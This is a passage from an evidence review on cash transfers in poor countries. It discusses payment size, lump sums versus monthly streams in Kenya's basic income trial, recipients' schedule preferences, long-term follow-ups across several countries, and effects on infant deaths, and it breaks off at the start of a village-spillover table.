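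This is a weak test for thresholds, partly because they differ between places. Each programme also contributes an average over all its recipients, so families that crossed a threshold are mixed in with families that were never near one. Most of the variation in size comes from comparing different programmes, and donors don't choose sizes at random. If they give larger payments where a cow or a shop costs more, every programme may be funding about the same purchase, and the effects will look proportional. A threshold could also lie above most of the sums that donors have tried. Comparing sizes within a single trial avoids the problem of differences between places, but the results vary widely. In the 18 such comparisons that the team tabulated, several from the same trial, effects range from 0.23 to 5.29 times what proportionality would predict. Half fall between 0.70 and 1.05.

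### Whether larger payments fade faster

Kondylis and Loeser also pooled cash trials and found that the consumption gains from larger transfers faded faster. This can be consistent with the proportional gains that Crosta and colleagues found, because Crosta and colleagues measured how the gain varied with transfer size at the time of the survey, on average 19 months after the first payment, rather than how quickly it shrank.

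Suppose that 18 months after the money arrives, a $500 payment and a $1,500 payment are both adding $2.50 a month per $100 given. A survey at 18 months would find gains exactly proportional to payment size. If the gain from the smaller payment then shrinks by a sixth each year and the gain from the larger one by 30 percent, two years later they are adding $1.74 and $1.23 per $100. The larger payment still adds more in total, but its advantage is narrowing. Crosta and colleagues let the gain vary with size and with time, but did not let it change at different rates for different payment sizes, so their model could not have detected this.

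The fall in the Kenyan ratio from 0.61 to 0.23 shows the same pattern in a single trial. The pattern fits poorly with Kondylis and Loeser's own model, which predicts that the effects of larger payments last longer. Falling returns would explain it, as would recipients spending large sums on roofs and furniture, which improve their lives but bring in little money. However, the pooled evidence that the effects of larger payments fade faster is thin. Kondylis and Loeser had 18 estimates from seven studies, while Crosta and colleagues had 82 consumption estimates from 45 programmes.

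### A threshold in Bangladesh

Balboni, Bandiera and colleagues reached a very different conclusion after following about 6,000 very poor households in rural Bangladesh for 11 years. The study began before the development organisation BRAC gave some of the households an asset, usually a cow, along with training and support. The assets were all worth about the same, but families had started with slightly different amounts of their own, so some were a little richer than others after the gift.

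The researchers then plotted each family's productive assets just after the gift against its assets some years later and looked for the S-shaped curve. They found a threshold at about $500 PPP, close to the price of a cow. Nearly all the families had been below it before the programme. The gift lifted roughly two thirds of them above it, and these families tended to keep accumulating assets and to move from casual labour into raising livestock, while the remaining third tended to fall back towards their earlier asset levels.

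The lottery decided who received a cow but not who started with slightly more wealth, so differences in ability could be mistaken for a threshold. The researchers' main defence is that families with similar differences in starting wealth did not diverge in the same way in villages without the programme. This makes ability a less likely explanation, but skill may matter only once a family has a cow to look after. The gift also came with training, so the threshold could be higher for people given only cash, and a figure from one cattle-keeping region may not apply elsewhere.

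The $500 PPP threshold refers to the productive assets a family owns. Families spend much of a cash payment on other things, so a payment of more than $500 can still leave them below it. On the pooled average, a lump sum adds about $22 to assets for every $100 paid. At that rate, a family starting with nothing would need about $2,300 in cash to reach $500 in assets, more than any of the five trials paid. Some families would need much less, because they already own some assets or would put nearly all the money into a cow. This could be one reason the effects of cash are nearly proportional to the payment even if the threshold in Bangladesh is real.

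### Sizes outside the trials

The five trials compared payments ranging from $204 PPP, about a tenth of a poor Kenyan family's yearly spending, to $1,890 PPP, slightly more than a full year's spending. The $1,890 would be about $2,350 in 2021 prices, adjusting only for US inflation.

A few of the pooled programmes paid more. GiveDirectly's payments in Uganda were around $2,500, the Kenyan basic income trial had paid between about $3,900 and $5,300 by the time of its surveys, and a scheme for small businesses in Burkina Faso paid about $8,500. None of these was among the trials that assigned different sums at random, and the recipients in Burkina Faso were not typical poor households.

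At the low end, the child nutrition trial in Rwanda included payments of just $17 a month. Over the year of the trial, gains in consumption were almost exactly proportional to payment size between $17 and $112 a month. Families were still being paid when consumption was measured, so this is evidence about relief.

Under the earlier illustrative assumptions, a family would need $12,800 to reach the poverty line on investment income alone, about 13 times the larger Kenyan payment at market exchange rates. Extending the straight-line relationship between payment size and effect that far would be a guess. A family can buy one cow, one roof and the stock for one shop with the sums in these trials, and nobody has randomly varied payments large enough to show what it would do with more.

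## Experiments that compared one large payment with monthly payments

The fullest comparison of payment schedules comes from the Kenyan basic income trial that Banerjee and colleagues began in 2018. Some villages received one large payment, some received about the same value in monthly payments over two years, and others began a monthly income that GiveDirectly promised to pay for twelve years. The newest results come from short phone surveys. The World Bank's *Cash Transfer Timing* (2024), a review of trials, reports that early in the pandemic, hunger fell most in the villages with the twelve-year promise. In 2022, people in those villages reported putting far more money into savings clubs than people in the other villages did.

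Most of what economists know about the trial still comes from a full survey in late 2019 and early 2020. GiveDirectly's *What we know so far about the long-term impacts of cash* (2026) lists no later round. The charity expects to release ten-year results within a year, but they come from a different programme, which paid lump sums.

### Equal money, different promises

The trial covers 14,474 households in 295 villages, according to J-PAL's *The Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the Covid-19 Pandemic*, a summary by a research network that runs randomized trials. The villages are in Siaya and Bomet, two of Kenya's poorer counties. At the start, 85 percent of households said they had gone hungry in the past year. A lottery divided the villages into four groups:

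| Group | Villages | Payment to each adult |
|---|---|---|
| Lump sum | 71 | About $500, in two halves two months apart |
| Two-year stream | 80 | $22.50 a month for two years |
| Twelve-year stream | 44 | $22.50 a month for twelve years |
| Comparison | 100 | None |

GiveDirectly paid every adult in the chosen villages, rich or poor, by mobile phone. Payments went to individuals, so a woman who left her husband kept hers. In lump-sum villages, a household with two or three adults received $1,000 to $1,500 in total.

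The lump sum and the two-year stream were worth the same. The stream's 24 payments of $22.50 add up to $540, which was worth about $500 when the payments began, at an interest rate of 8 percent a year. The twelve-year stream adds up to $3,240 per adult, which was worth about $2,100 at the start at the same interest rate.

When interviewers returned in late 2019, households in the two-year and twelve-year villages had received almost exactly the same amount, in the same monthly instalments. The only difference was that people in the twelve-year villages expected ten more years of payments. Comparing these two groups therefore shows the effect of expecting future payments, and comparing the lump-sum group with the two-year group shows mainly the effect of paying all at once instead of monthly.

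The second comparison is slightly uneven. Lump-sum households had received about a tenth more money, and had received it well over a year before the survey. The average dollar of the monthly payments had arrived less than a year before the survey, so investments made with it had less time to pay off.

### Businesses, income and work

The table shows how each group differed from the comparison villages at the two-year survey. An asterisk marks a difference that would arise by chance less than 5 percent of the time if the payments had no effect.

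| Outcome | Lump sum | Two-year stream | Twelve-year stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of businesses, including farms | +20%* | +5% | +14%* |
| Their revenue | +72%* | +15% | +41%* |
| Their revenue minus costs | +65%* | +27% | +52%* |
| Household income, excluding transfers | +51%* | +27% | +20% |
| Household consumption | +7% | +8%* | +5% |
| Food consumption | +6%* | +10%* | +10%* |
| Hours worked | +3% | +4% | +2% |
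| Share of respondents with signs of depression (47% in comparison villages) | −4 points* | −7 points* | −8 points* |

Most of the business growth was in shops. The average comparison village had about 16 non-farm businesses. Lump-sum villages had 6.6 more, twelve-year villages 5.6 more and two-year villages 2.9 more. Many of the new shops sold goods made elsewhere, so part of the extra revenue went to suppliers outside the village.

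Total working hours did not fall in any group, but households in the twelve-year villages worked about 100 fewer hours a year for wages and about 100 more in their own non-farm businesses. Village elders there reported farm wages about 20 percent higher and construction wages 40 percent higher than in comparison villages. People also moved into the lump-sum villages, which ended up with 13 percent more households than comparison villages, so some of their economic growth reflects more residents. Two-year villages had almost no extra households.

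The income figures are the least reliable in the table. The lump sum's 51 percent gain has a margin of error from about 6 to 95 percent. Recorded consumption in the comparison villages was about three times recorded income, which suggests that the survey missed much of what people earned. Consumption is a better guide to living standards, and it rose by only 5 to 8 percent. The money flowing into the villages equaled 11 or 12 percent of what comparison households spent, so families receiving monthly payments were not spending all of it.

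The lump sum clearly beat the two-year monthly payments on the number of businesses and their revenue. It also led the twelve-year payments on both measures, but chance alone would produce a lead that large about one time in four. The twelve-year payments led the two-year payments by a margin that chance would produce about one time in eight. Banerjee and colleagues had not expected the trial to be large enough to separate the three groups at this stage, and they call the comparisons between them suggestive. Michigan Public (2023) therefore overstated the evidence when it reported that lump-sum recipients did best, even compared with people who had ten more years of income coming.

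### Saving up for a business

The lump sum produced more businesses than the two-year stream of monthly payments, although both were worth the same. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that saving and borrowing are hard in these villages and that some investments require a lot of money upfront. This fits their lumpy-purchase model, in which a short stream is nearly over by the time a family could afford a shop.

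Some of the spending data fit this account. Families in the two-year villages were about as likely as the others to buy large items. The share that had spent at least 5,000 shillings (about $50) on a single item in the past year rose by 11 percentage points, from 25 percent, compared with 9 points in each of the other groups. But most of these purchases were for the home, and the value of household goods rose more in the two-year villages than in the twelve-year ones. A family that doesn't expect to start a business might spend its money on furniture or a better house instead.

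The promise of twelve years of income doesn't seem to have helped people borrow, since households in the twelve-year villages had no more debt than those in the comparison villages. They used savings clubs instead. If 20 neighbours each put their full $22.50 into a club every month, a different member collects $450 each time, almost as much as the lump sum, though the last in line waits 20 months.

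In the 2022 phone survey, households in the twelve-year villages reported paying about 70 percent more a year into these clubs than comparison households, and lump-sum households reported paying 16 percent more. The two-year households' contributions were not statistically different from the comparison group's.

The two-year figure is hard to interpret because the survey covered the previous three years. The two-year stream had ended by the middle of 2020, so for most of that period those households had no monthly payment to put into a club. They may have saved much more while the payments lasted. Lump-sum villages saved less in clubs than twelve-year villages because recipients there had already received a large sum and had less reason to build up another. The survey does show that people with a long, steady income use clubs to turn part of it into larger sums.

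### What two years of data leave open

By the two-year survey, the groups had received equal amounts, but the donor had committed more to the twelve-year group. At 8 percent interest, the twelve-year promise costs more than four times as much as the lump sum. That doesn't mean the lump sum achieved the same for a quarter of the price, because families in the twelve-year villages still had ten years of payments to come. Even if those payments only bought food, they would provide far more relief than the lump sum could.

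The survey also took place too early, just under two years after the payment, to show how long the lump sum's gains last. New shops can fail in their third or fourth year. People who receive monthly payments for twelve years might overtake lump-sum recipients later because they can wait for a good opportunity, pay for a child's secondary school or replace a cow that dies. They might also start saving more of each payment as the end approaches in 2030, as some households that receive payments for a short period do in the researchers' model.

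It is also unclear how much people believed the promise. In Siaya, the researchers chose areas where GiveDirectly had mostly not worked before. A farmer who doubted in 2018 that a foreign charity would still be paying in 2030 would have behaved more like someone on the two-year stream. If many people had this doubt at first, the early results understate the effect of a promise people trust.

### What recipients choose

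Another kind of evidence is which payment schedule people prefer. Kansikas, Mani and Niehaus (2026), in *Structuring cash transfers*, offered 513 poor households in Siaya about $1,000 each from GiveDirectly over the following year and asked them to rank receiving it in one, two, four or twelve equal payments. To encourage honest answers, staff told households they would have a better than even chance of getting the schedule they ranked highest among those GiveDirectly used.

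Almost all households preferred large payments, with 62.6 percent choosing two payments and 35.6 percent choosing one. Only 0.4 percent preferred twelve monthly payments, the schedule closest to that of most government programmes, and 86 percent ranked it last. About 40 percent said they needed to pay for something big or wanted to save on fixed costs such as transport. Others worried that small sums would be spent on daily needs, or that keeping money at home was dangerous. Some who chose two payments planned to build a house with the first and start a business with the second.

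Phone fees were not the reason. Withdrawing the money in twelve parts instead of two would have cost only about $5 more, and just two households mentioned fees.

Given their preferred number of payments, 27 percent of people also wanted the first one at least a month later than the earliest date, usually by no more than two months. Some wanted time to plan, and others wanted the money after planting, when they would be free to build and materials would be cheaper. Kansikas and colleagues could not predict people's preferences from household characteristics, even with machine learning, so to respect them, a programme would have to ask.

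GiveDirectly later asked past and future recipients in Kenya, Liberia and Malawi how they would divide a grant over a year if they could choose any schedule. Between 60 and 80 percent in each country wanted at most two payments, and nobody chose monthly payments. One Liberian wanted 70 percent in January for seeds and tools and the rest in February for school fees. These answers were hypothetical, and GiveDirectly's recipients may think of its grants as large sums, but the answers match the real choices people made in Siaya.

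The Rwandan child nutrition trial also let some families choose, but their preference for a lump sum was weaker. According to the World Bank, 65 percent picked it over twelve monthly payments. None of these studies offered a choice between a lump sum and many years of income, so they don't show whether a Kenyan farmer would rather have $500 now or $22.50 a month until 2030.

Recipients did not always choose the start date that raised their income most. Kansikas and colleagues randomized the start date for most households, and also re-analysed another GiveDirectly trial in the same region that had varied start dates. In both trials, households that received their money towards the middle of the year later had higher incomes than those paid at the start of the year, at no extra cost to the donor.

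Most people asked for the money immediately, and part of the reason seems to be that they were short of cash when they had to decide. GiveDirectly sent every household a $35 test payment either about four weeks or about four days before the interview. Those paid about four days before had roughly $6 more in hand and were 13.6 percentage points more likely to postpone some of the main transfer. The researchers estimate that this shift in preferred dates was enough to raise earnings by about $41 a year. That estimate depends on several steps, but it suggests that a small payment just before an important decision can improve the decision.

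### Matching the schedule to the purpose

The Kenyan evidence suggests that the best ways to help people start businesses are a lump sum or a monthly income they can rely on for many years. The lump sum does this with far less money. Monthly payments over a short period help least, although many aid projects last about two years. It is unclear whether a lump sum works better as one payment or two. A single payment had larger estimated effects in Siaya, but the estimates were too imprecise to rely on.

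Monthly payments appear to do more for food consumption while they last. In Kenya, it rose by about 10 percent with either stream of monthly payments and by 6 percent with the lump sum, though the difference could be chance. Children's height and weight improved only in the villages paid monthly for two years, and the gain was small, at 0.07 standard deviations. In the lump-sum villages, the share of children scoring over 250 points on the primary-school leaving exam rose by 8 percentage points, from 57 percent.

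Payment frequency seems to matter less than whether the payments are still arriving. In Nigeria, families paid monthly and families paid quarterly ate equally well, and recipients on average consumed 25 percent more than families with no transfer. Another Kenyan trial found no difference in food security between weekly payments and a lump sum. In Rwanda, the lump sum was slightly better for children's weight and arm circumference, and monthly payments were slightly better for height. The World Bank concludes from these and similar trials that frequency alone makes little difference, but there are few such trials, and a small one can easily miss a modest effect. A programme that pays quarterly to save on administration is unlikely to be much less effective than one that pays monthly.

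The lump sum raised income most but reduced depression by only about half as much as the twelve-year stream. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that people who have put a large sum into a business worry about losing it, with no further payments to fall back on. A simpler possibility is that people on the streams felt better because they had been paid within the past month. In Nigeria, recipients' gains in well-being disappeared once the transfers ended, which fits this explanation. But in the earlier Kenyan trial, people who received a lump sum had lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol than those paid monthly, although the difference had gone by the second survey. In the basic income trial, all three payment groups rated their lives higher than the comparison group did, by equal amounts, and reported domestic violence fell most with the lump sum.

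The twelve-year stream's clearest advantage is protection from shocks. In the pandemic phone survey, 57 percent of households in the twelve-year villages reported hunger, against 68 percent in the comparison villages. The lump sum and the two-year stream reduced hunger by about half as much. The World Bank attributes the difference mainly to the twelve-year households' knowledge that more money was coming, which lets families plan and take risks. But a more direct explanation is that these households had been sent money more recently. According to payment records from the summer of 2020, 83 percent of them had been sent money within the past 40 days, compared with 1 percent of the two-year households and none of the lump-sum ones. The trial can't separate the effect of expecting future payments from the effect of these recent ones.

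A long stream of monthly payments protects families only if the donor keeps paying when times are bad. A fund whose value rises and falls with the share prices of AI companies would need reserves to guarantee those payments. Without reserves, it would be safer to pay lump sums from money it already holds.

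## Follow-up surveys years after the money stopped

The Kenyan basic income trial has mostly early results so far, but researchers have followed up on other programmes after five, nine and twelve years. Some recipients were still well ahead of the comparison group, while others had lost most of their lead, usually because the comparison group had caught up. In the table, years run from the payment or asset handover, except in Malawi, where they run from the last monthly payment.

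| Programme | What people received | Years later | Gain that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sri Lanka, owners of very small businesses | $100 or $200 | 5 | Men: $8 to $12 more profit a month. Women: none |
| West Bengal, very poor households | An asset, an allowance and coaching, costing $2,163 PPP | 10 | Consumption 22% higher |
| Uganda, young adults | About $380 | 9 | Earnings about $2 a month higher, which could be chance |
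| Uganda, the same people | | 12 | Earnings about $7 a month (22%) higher, all of it among men |
| Malawi, girls and young women | About $10 a month for two years | 2 | More schooling and fewer births, but only among former dropouts |
| Kenya, first GiveDirectly trial | $404 or $1,525 PPP | 3 | Assets about 40% higher, no clear gain in consumption |
| Kenya, village-wide payments | $1,871 PPP | 3 to 7 | Consumption 10% to 13% higher |

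### Small firms in Sri Lanka

The smallest one-off grants in the table had a lasting effect. *One-time Transfers of Cash or Capital Have Long-Lasting Effects on Microenterprises* (De Mel, McKenzie and Woodruff) followed 387 owners of very small businesses, 215 of whom had received a single grant. Five years later, men with a grant were 10 percentage points more likely to still be in business than men without one, and their profits were higher. At $8 a month in extra profit, a $200 grant pays for itself in a little over two years. If returns diminished and saving were easy, the advantage should have shrunk as the men without grants built up their own stock.

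Women's businesses showed no such gain. A survey of a woman's own business would miss any money she put into her husband's, so her household may still have benefited. In a later trial with 1,256 Sri Lankan women, the same economists offered business training and gave some of the women a cash grant as well. Training alone improved how existing owners ran their businesses but not how much they earned. Those who also got cash earned more at first, but the extra profit had disappeared after two years, according to IPA's *The Impact of Training and Cash Grants on Female-owned Businesses*.

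### Ten years in West Bengal

The longest-lasting gains in consumption come from a programme that gave very poor families more than cash. Bandhan, an Indian charity, asked the residents of 120 hamlets to rank their neighbours by wealth, then looked among the poorest fifth for families with little land, no productive assets and a woman able to work. It found 978 such families and offered the programme to 514 of them, chosen by lottery. Families chose an asset, such as two cows, four goats or the stock for a small shop. Bandhan also paid them a weekly allowance for 30 to 40 weeks and had staff visit weekly for 18 months. About 56 percent of the cost, or $1,200 PPP, went directly to the families.

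Banerjee, Duflo and Sharma (2020), in *Long-term Effects of the Targeting the Ultra Poor Program*, surveyed the families four times over ten years and found 90 percent of them in the last round. At the start, the average person consumed $1.35 a day. Ten years later, people in families offered Bandhan's program consumed $3.53 a day, compared with $2.90 in the comparison group. The consumption gap widened until year seven and then held steady. Monthly household income was $680, compared with $497.

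These averages understate what participants gained, because only 266 of the 514 families accepted the offer. If the families that declined gained nothing, those that took part gained about $1.20 a day per person. That is slightly more than the average shortfall of $1.05, although the two figures use different price years.

The cows and goats explain only the early part of this gain. At 18 months, the families in the programme earned about $10 a month more from livestock and nothing extra from wages. By year three they had started other small businesses, which by year seven were bringing in $68 a month more than the comparison group's. Later, their wages also rose above the comparison group's. They had no more migrant workers than the comparison group, but their migrants stayed away 25 days longer and were less likely to go to Kolkata, the nearest big city. In year ten, each migrant earned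 $51 a month more. Banerjee and colleagues can't tell whether the programme gave these families the money for a longer journey, better information or more confidence.

By year ten, the benefits in West Bengal added up to 3.8 times the cost, but its early results were the best of the six places where researchers had tested similar programmes. If the gains elsewhere grew in the same proportions over time, the programmes in Ethiopia and Pakistan would also repay their cost, Ghana's would almost do so, and Peru's would not. The comparison families in West Bengal may eventually catch up, since their consumption had more than doubled without any help.

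The original programme in Bangladesh also produced gains, mostly from livestock, that lasted at least seven years. But the comparison families received the programme after year four. From then on, researchers had to estimate how those families would have fared without it, so the seven-year result is less certain than the four-year one. The 11-year data that Balboni and colleagues used have the same limitation.

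### Uganda's youth grants

In 2008 the Ugandan government gave grants to young adults in the north, which was recovering from an insurgency. People applied in groups of about 22 with a plan for learning a trade and buying tools, and a lottery chose 265 of the 535 eligible groups. The government paid each chosen group a lump sum, averaging $382 a person, or about a year's income, and nobody checked how they spent it.

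Four years after the grants, recipients were working 17 percent more and earning 38 percent more than the comparison group. But Blattman, Fiala and Martinez (2020) found in *The Long-Term Impacts of Grants on Poverty* that after nine years the two groups had about the same employment, earnings and consumption. Recipients had stopped adding to their investments, while people in the comparison group had found casual work or started businesses. Recipients still owned more durable goods and were more likely to work in a skilled trade.

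Even if the gains did fade, the grants paid off. At 2008 prices and exchange rates, recipients earned about $8.40 a month more than the comparison group after two years, $10.60 more after four and $2.40 more after nine. If the gap changed steadily between surveys, the extra earnings totaled about $720 over nine years, nearly twice the average grant. This estimate ignores the government's administrative costs and the lower value of later earnings.

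It is also unclear how far the gains had faded. The 95 percent interval around the $2.40 estimate runs from a loss of about $7 a month to a gain of about $12, which includes the whole four-year effect. The World Bank, in *How long do the effects of cash grants last?* (2019), nonetheless counted the nine-year survey as more evidence that cash does little for earnings in the long run. The convergence in consumption makes catch-up more likely, but the earnings figures alone can't establish it.

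When researchers returned in 2020, during Uganda's first pandemic lockdown, the earnings gap had reopened to about $7 a month. Fiala, Rose and colleagues (2023), in *The (very) long-run impacts of cash grants during a crisis*, found that incomes had fallen in both groups, but less among recipients. A gap this large would arise by chance about 8 percent of the time. It came mostly from male recipients, who worked longer hours and were more likely to have a skilled trade than men in the comparison group. Women had gained as much as men after four years, but by year twelve their estimated gain was less than a third of the average and could be due to chance. Food security was no better for recipients of either sex.

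Skills learned 12 years earlier may have protected men's incomes in the lockdown. But Fiala and colleagues could not rule out that the true effect was the same in years nine and twelve, so random error could explain much of the apparent fall and recovery. When they averaged each person's income over the two surveys, recipients still had higher incomes than non-recipients. In the published version, *Timing matters* (2025), they caution that the difference between men and women may not be conclusive either.

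### Payments to girls in Malawi

The gains in Malawi faded much sooner. The trial covered 3,796 unmarried girls and young women aged 13 to 22 in Zomba, a poor farming district, according to J-PAL. For two years, until December 2009, some families received about $10 a month with no conditions, and others received the money only if the girl attended school. The researchers returned more than two years after the last payment.

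The unconditional payments reduced teenage marriage, pregnancy and HIV infection while they lasted. In *When the Money Runs Out*, Baird, McIntosh and Özler (2019) found that these effects had disappeared by the later survey, after marriages and births surged as soon as the payments ended. The young women who had received unconditional payments had married later, but they reported less control over their lives than either the comparison group or those whose payments had conditions.

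The payments had more lasting effects on girls who had already left school. All payments to this group had conditions, and many of the girls went back to school. More than two years after the money stopped, they had more schooling and fewer children than the comparison group, and had married later. But they weren't earning or consuming more than the comparison group. Baird and colleagues argue that a programme has lasting effects only if it builds up something that keeps producing returns, such as livestock, skills or health. In Zomba, only 6 percent of the dropouts in the comparison group had done any paid work or self-employment in the previous week, so extra schooling had little chance to raise earnings.

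Among girls who had been in school from the start, 88 percent of the comparison group finished primary school, so the payments had little room to raise the completion rate. However, children born during the programme to recipients of unconditional payments were taller for their age than children in the comparison group. Their mothers had eaten better and been less distressed while receiving the money. GiveDirectly cites a similar result from Nicaragua, where boys whose mothers had received cash during pregnancy did better on cognitive tests years later.

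### Neighbours or other villages in Kenya

About three years after GiveDirectly's first Kenyan payments, Haushofer and Jeremy Shapiro surveyed the families again. Recipients consumed more and had more assets and better food security than poor families in the same villages who had lost the lottery. Compared with poor families in the 60 villages where nobody had received money, recipients had about 40 percent more assets but no clear gain in consumption.

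The two comparisons differ because the neighbours who missed out were consuming less than families in the other villages. Suppose recipients consume $110 a month, their neighbours $95 and families elsewhere $105. The gain is $15 compared with neighbours but $5 compared with families elsewhere. If the transfers made the neighbours poorer, for instance because they sold livestock to recipients and lost income as a result, comparing recipients with them exaggerates the benefit. The comparison with other villages was also imperfect, because the researchers selected those families about a year later from those who still had thatched roofs, and so missed any family that had bought a metal roof in the meantime.

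Baird and colleagues read the three-year results as another case of convergence, like Uganda's. But Egger and colleagues, in their later village-wide trial, could from the start compare villages that received transfers with villages that did not. *Can Cash Transfers Save Lives?* (2025), by Walker, Shankar and colleagues, cites unpublished results from that trial in a footnote. Consumption was 13 percent higher 18 months after the transfers and 10 to 13 percent higher after three to seven years, so there was little sign that the gain had faded.

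Recipients usually spend about $2,500 PPP a year, so the gain is $250 to $325 a year, or 13 to 17 cents a year for each dollar they had received. For a family of five, that is 14 to 18 cents per person per day. The gain has lasted, but it closes only about a sixth of the average gap to the poverty line.

### Child deaths

A child who survives infancy because of a transfer is still alive even if the household's extra income disappears. Measuring the effect on infant survival takes a very large trial, because even in poor Kenyan families most babies survive. In the comparison households of the village-wide trial, about 40 of every 1,000 babies died before their first birthday. With 500 births in each group, halving that rate would mean 10 deaths instead of 20, a difference that chance could easily produce. In the Rwandan child nutrition trial, which had this problem, 13 children died in the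 comparison group and 2 died in families that received the large payment, but the difference was not statistically significant after adjusting for the number of outcomes tested.

Walker and colleagues therefore set out to count every birth. Between April and November 2023, interviewers visited households in all 653 study villages and asked women about each child they had given birth to. More than 92 percent of households answered, and the team also traced some of the 6 percent that had moved away. This produced records of 101,405 births. When a child under five had died, interviewers asked the family standard questions about the illness and the circumstances of the death, and software used the answers to assign a probable cause.

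The main analysis covers 6,347 births to eligible families between 2015 and 2017, when GiveDirectly was making the payments. Among recipient families in areas where most villages received money, infant deaths fell by 19.5 per 1,000 births, or 48 percent, and deaths before age five fell by 45 percent. These figures include the effect of money paid to other villages nearby. Per 1,000 births, deaths before age five fell by at least as much as deaths before age one, so the infants who survived did not simply die a few years later.

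The researchers are more certain that deaths fell than of how much. The results remained statistically significant after they adjusted for running several tests. But a simpler method, which does not account for exactly how much money each surrounding area received, puts the fall in deaths before five at 31 percent rather than 45 percent. The estimates also rest on a modest number of deaths, even with a census this large, since 6,347 births would include about 250 infant deaths at the comparison rate. Families were recalling events from years earlier, but death rates in the two groups of villages had been similar before the payments began.

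#### Timing around birth

The effect on infant deaths depended heavily on when the money came. When families were receiving payments in the month of birth, about 40 fewer babies died per 1,000 births, which would bring infant mortality down to roughly the level of a rich country. The researchers found essentially no reduction when the last payment came 4 to 12 months before the birth, and little when the first payment came more than four months after it. Most families spent a large part of the money within a few months, and few seem to have saved it for a delivery, even if they knew a baby was coming. The payments were spread over eight months, so the researchers can't isolate the effect of money in any single month.

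The researchers also checked whether the transfers had changed which women had babies. The share of women giving birth rose by 10 percent, but mainly more than two years after payments began. Infant deaths fell most in the first nine months, among babies whose mothers were already pregnant when they learned they would get the money.

#### Hospitals and rest

Hospital births rose from 44 to 64 percent of deliveries. A hospital birth cost about $137, compared with $17 at a public dispensary, so the cash could have let more families afford one. But the increase happened only among families living nearer to a hospital, about 23 minutes away on average. Families farther away, about 55 minutes on average, did not use hospitals significantly more, yet infant deaths among them still fell by about 20 per 1,000 births.

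Rest and better health probably explain some of the reduction. Recipient women in the last three months of pregnancy or the first three months after birth worked 24 fewer hours a week, a cut of about half, and reported fewer serious health problems. Deaths from causes linked to pregnancy and birth, such as premature delivery, fell by 75 percent. Hospital access may add to these benefits, but the data are too imprecise to estimate by how much.

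Nearly all the reduction in deaths occurred among the poorer half of recipient families. Deaths also fell most in families that the researchers predicted would gain least in consumption and assets. A family that uses its transfer for a hospital delivery and time off work has less left to buy assets such as a cow. A funder that selects families by how much their income is likely to rise could therefore miss those whose babies are most at risk.

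The benefit did not extend to later births. Between 2018 and 2021, infant death rates in recipient families were statistically no different from those in the comparison group, even though recipients were still consuming more. Paying each family around the time of a birth would have saved more children for the same money. At 40 fewer deaths per 1,000 births, paying $1,000 to every eligible family at that time would cost about $25,000 in transfers for each infant death prevented, before delivery costs. GiveDirectly, which is piloting payments to pregnant women in Kenya, says its programmes will always cost more per life saved than the most effective health programmes. That comparison leaves out the money's other effects on families.

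### Why some gains lasted

Payment size does not explain which gains lasted. Men in Sri Lanka kept their gains from payments of $100 or $200, while Ugandans who received a year's income lost most of theirs, at least for a time. The type of recipient may matter more, since the Sri Lankan men already had a business to put the money into, while many of the Ugandans were learning a trade from scratch. Women did worse than men in both countries, but the West Bengal programme worked through women and its gains lasted. Part of the difference may be that the researchers there measured the whole household's income, including what grown children sent home.

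Economists often credit added support, such as coaching or training, with making gains last. In West Bengal, this support took up a large share of the budget, but the trial had no group that received the same $2,163 PPP in cash, so nobody knows how much the coaching contributed. The Kenyan village-wide payments came with no coaching, and consumption was still higher years later. Sri Lankan women's profits fell back despite training. Ugandan recipients had 340 more hours of vocational training than the comparison group.

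Economic growth can help the comparison group catch up, but it doesn't always close the gap. Northern Uganda became more stable, and people without grants found other ways to earn as much. In West Bengal, consumption in the comparison group doubled, yet families in the programme stayed ahead because they found better-paid work as the economy grew. A payment is more likely to have lasting effects if it gives people opportunities that others can't soon reach on their own. It's hard to predict where that will happen, because the West Bengal programme had not set out to encourage the migration that sustained its gains.

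### Who the surveys miss

Researchers lose track of more people the longer they wait to do a follow-up survey. If recipients who prosper move to the city and interviewers can't find them, the recipients they do survey will be poorer on average than the full group. In West Bengal, leaving out migrants would have understated the effect on consumption by 10 to 30 percent.

Fiala and colleagues dealt with this problem in Uganda by reaching 48 percent of people by phone, then searching in person for a random sample of about 45 percent of the rest. They found more than two thirds of that sample. Because the sample was random, each person in it could represent others whom the researchers hadn't looked for. This gave an effective response rate of 83 percent for much less than the cost of searching for everyone. The remaining 17 percent could still differ from the rest, and under the most cautious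 assumptions about them, the income gain was no longer statistically significant even at the 10 percent level.

Few trials have results beyond four years, partly because comparison groups often receive the programme before anyone can measure its long-term effects. The trials that do may not be typical, because researchers and funders have more reason to return to a programme that looked successful early on.

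## Village-wide experiments: the multiplier, prices and effects on neighbours

When a family spends a $1,000 transfer, most of the money becomes other people's income. The trials covered so far mostly followed the families that received cash, so they could not show what shopkeepers and farm labourers gained, or whether the extra spending raised food prices for everyone else. If a programme pays a large share of a region's households, these spillovers could add a lot to the benefit or cancel part of it.

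Comparing recipients with their neighbours exaggerates the gain if the transfers made the neighbours poorer, as may have happened in GiveDirectly's first Kenyan trial. It understates the gain if the neighbours benefited too. For example, if recipients consume $300 more a year and their neighbours consume $100 more because they sell things to the recipients, the comparison shows a gain of only $200.

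Comparing whole villages removes part of the problem, but villages trade with each other, so money paid in one soon reaches shops in the next. In Kenya's Siaya county, for example, the average household lives within 2 kilometres of seven other villages. To measure these effects, researchers can randomize both the share of villages in each area that receive cash and which villages those are.

### Two lotteries in Siaya

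Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2022), in *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*, used this design in the Kenyan trial whose effects on infant deaths appear in the previous section. They divided 653 villages, home to about 280,000 people, into 68 areas. One lottery assigned 33 areas to high saturation and 35 to low saturation. A second lottery chose two thirds of the villages in each high-saturation area and one third in each low-saturation area. In the 328 chosen villages, GiveDirectly paid about $1,000 to every household with a thatched roof, reaching more than 10,500 households. These payments equalled about 16 percent of the villages' GDP in the peak 12 months and 24 percent over the two years of payments.

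As a result, chance determined how much cash arrived near each household, from nothing to 25 percent of local GDP within 2 kilometres. The researchers estimated how consumption, wages and sales changed as this amount rose. They tested distances from 2 to 20 kilometres and, using a statistical rule fixed in advance, nearly always found that only cash within 2 kilometres mattered. Consumption and business revenue rose roughly in a straight line with the amount of cash, so there was no sign that an area needs a minimum inflow before its economy responds.

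Interviewers surveyed 8,239 households, typically 11 months after the last payment, along with more than 3,000 non-farm businesses. They also collected the prices of 70 products every month in 61 markets.

### Gains for families that received nothing

The table shows yearly effects in PPP dollars, apart from hours worked. An asterisk marks an effect that would arise by chance less than 5 percent of the time.

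| Outcome | Recipient households | Non-recipient households |
|---|---|---|
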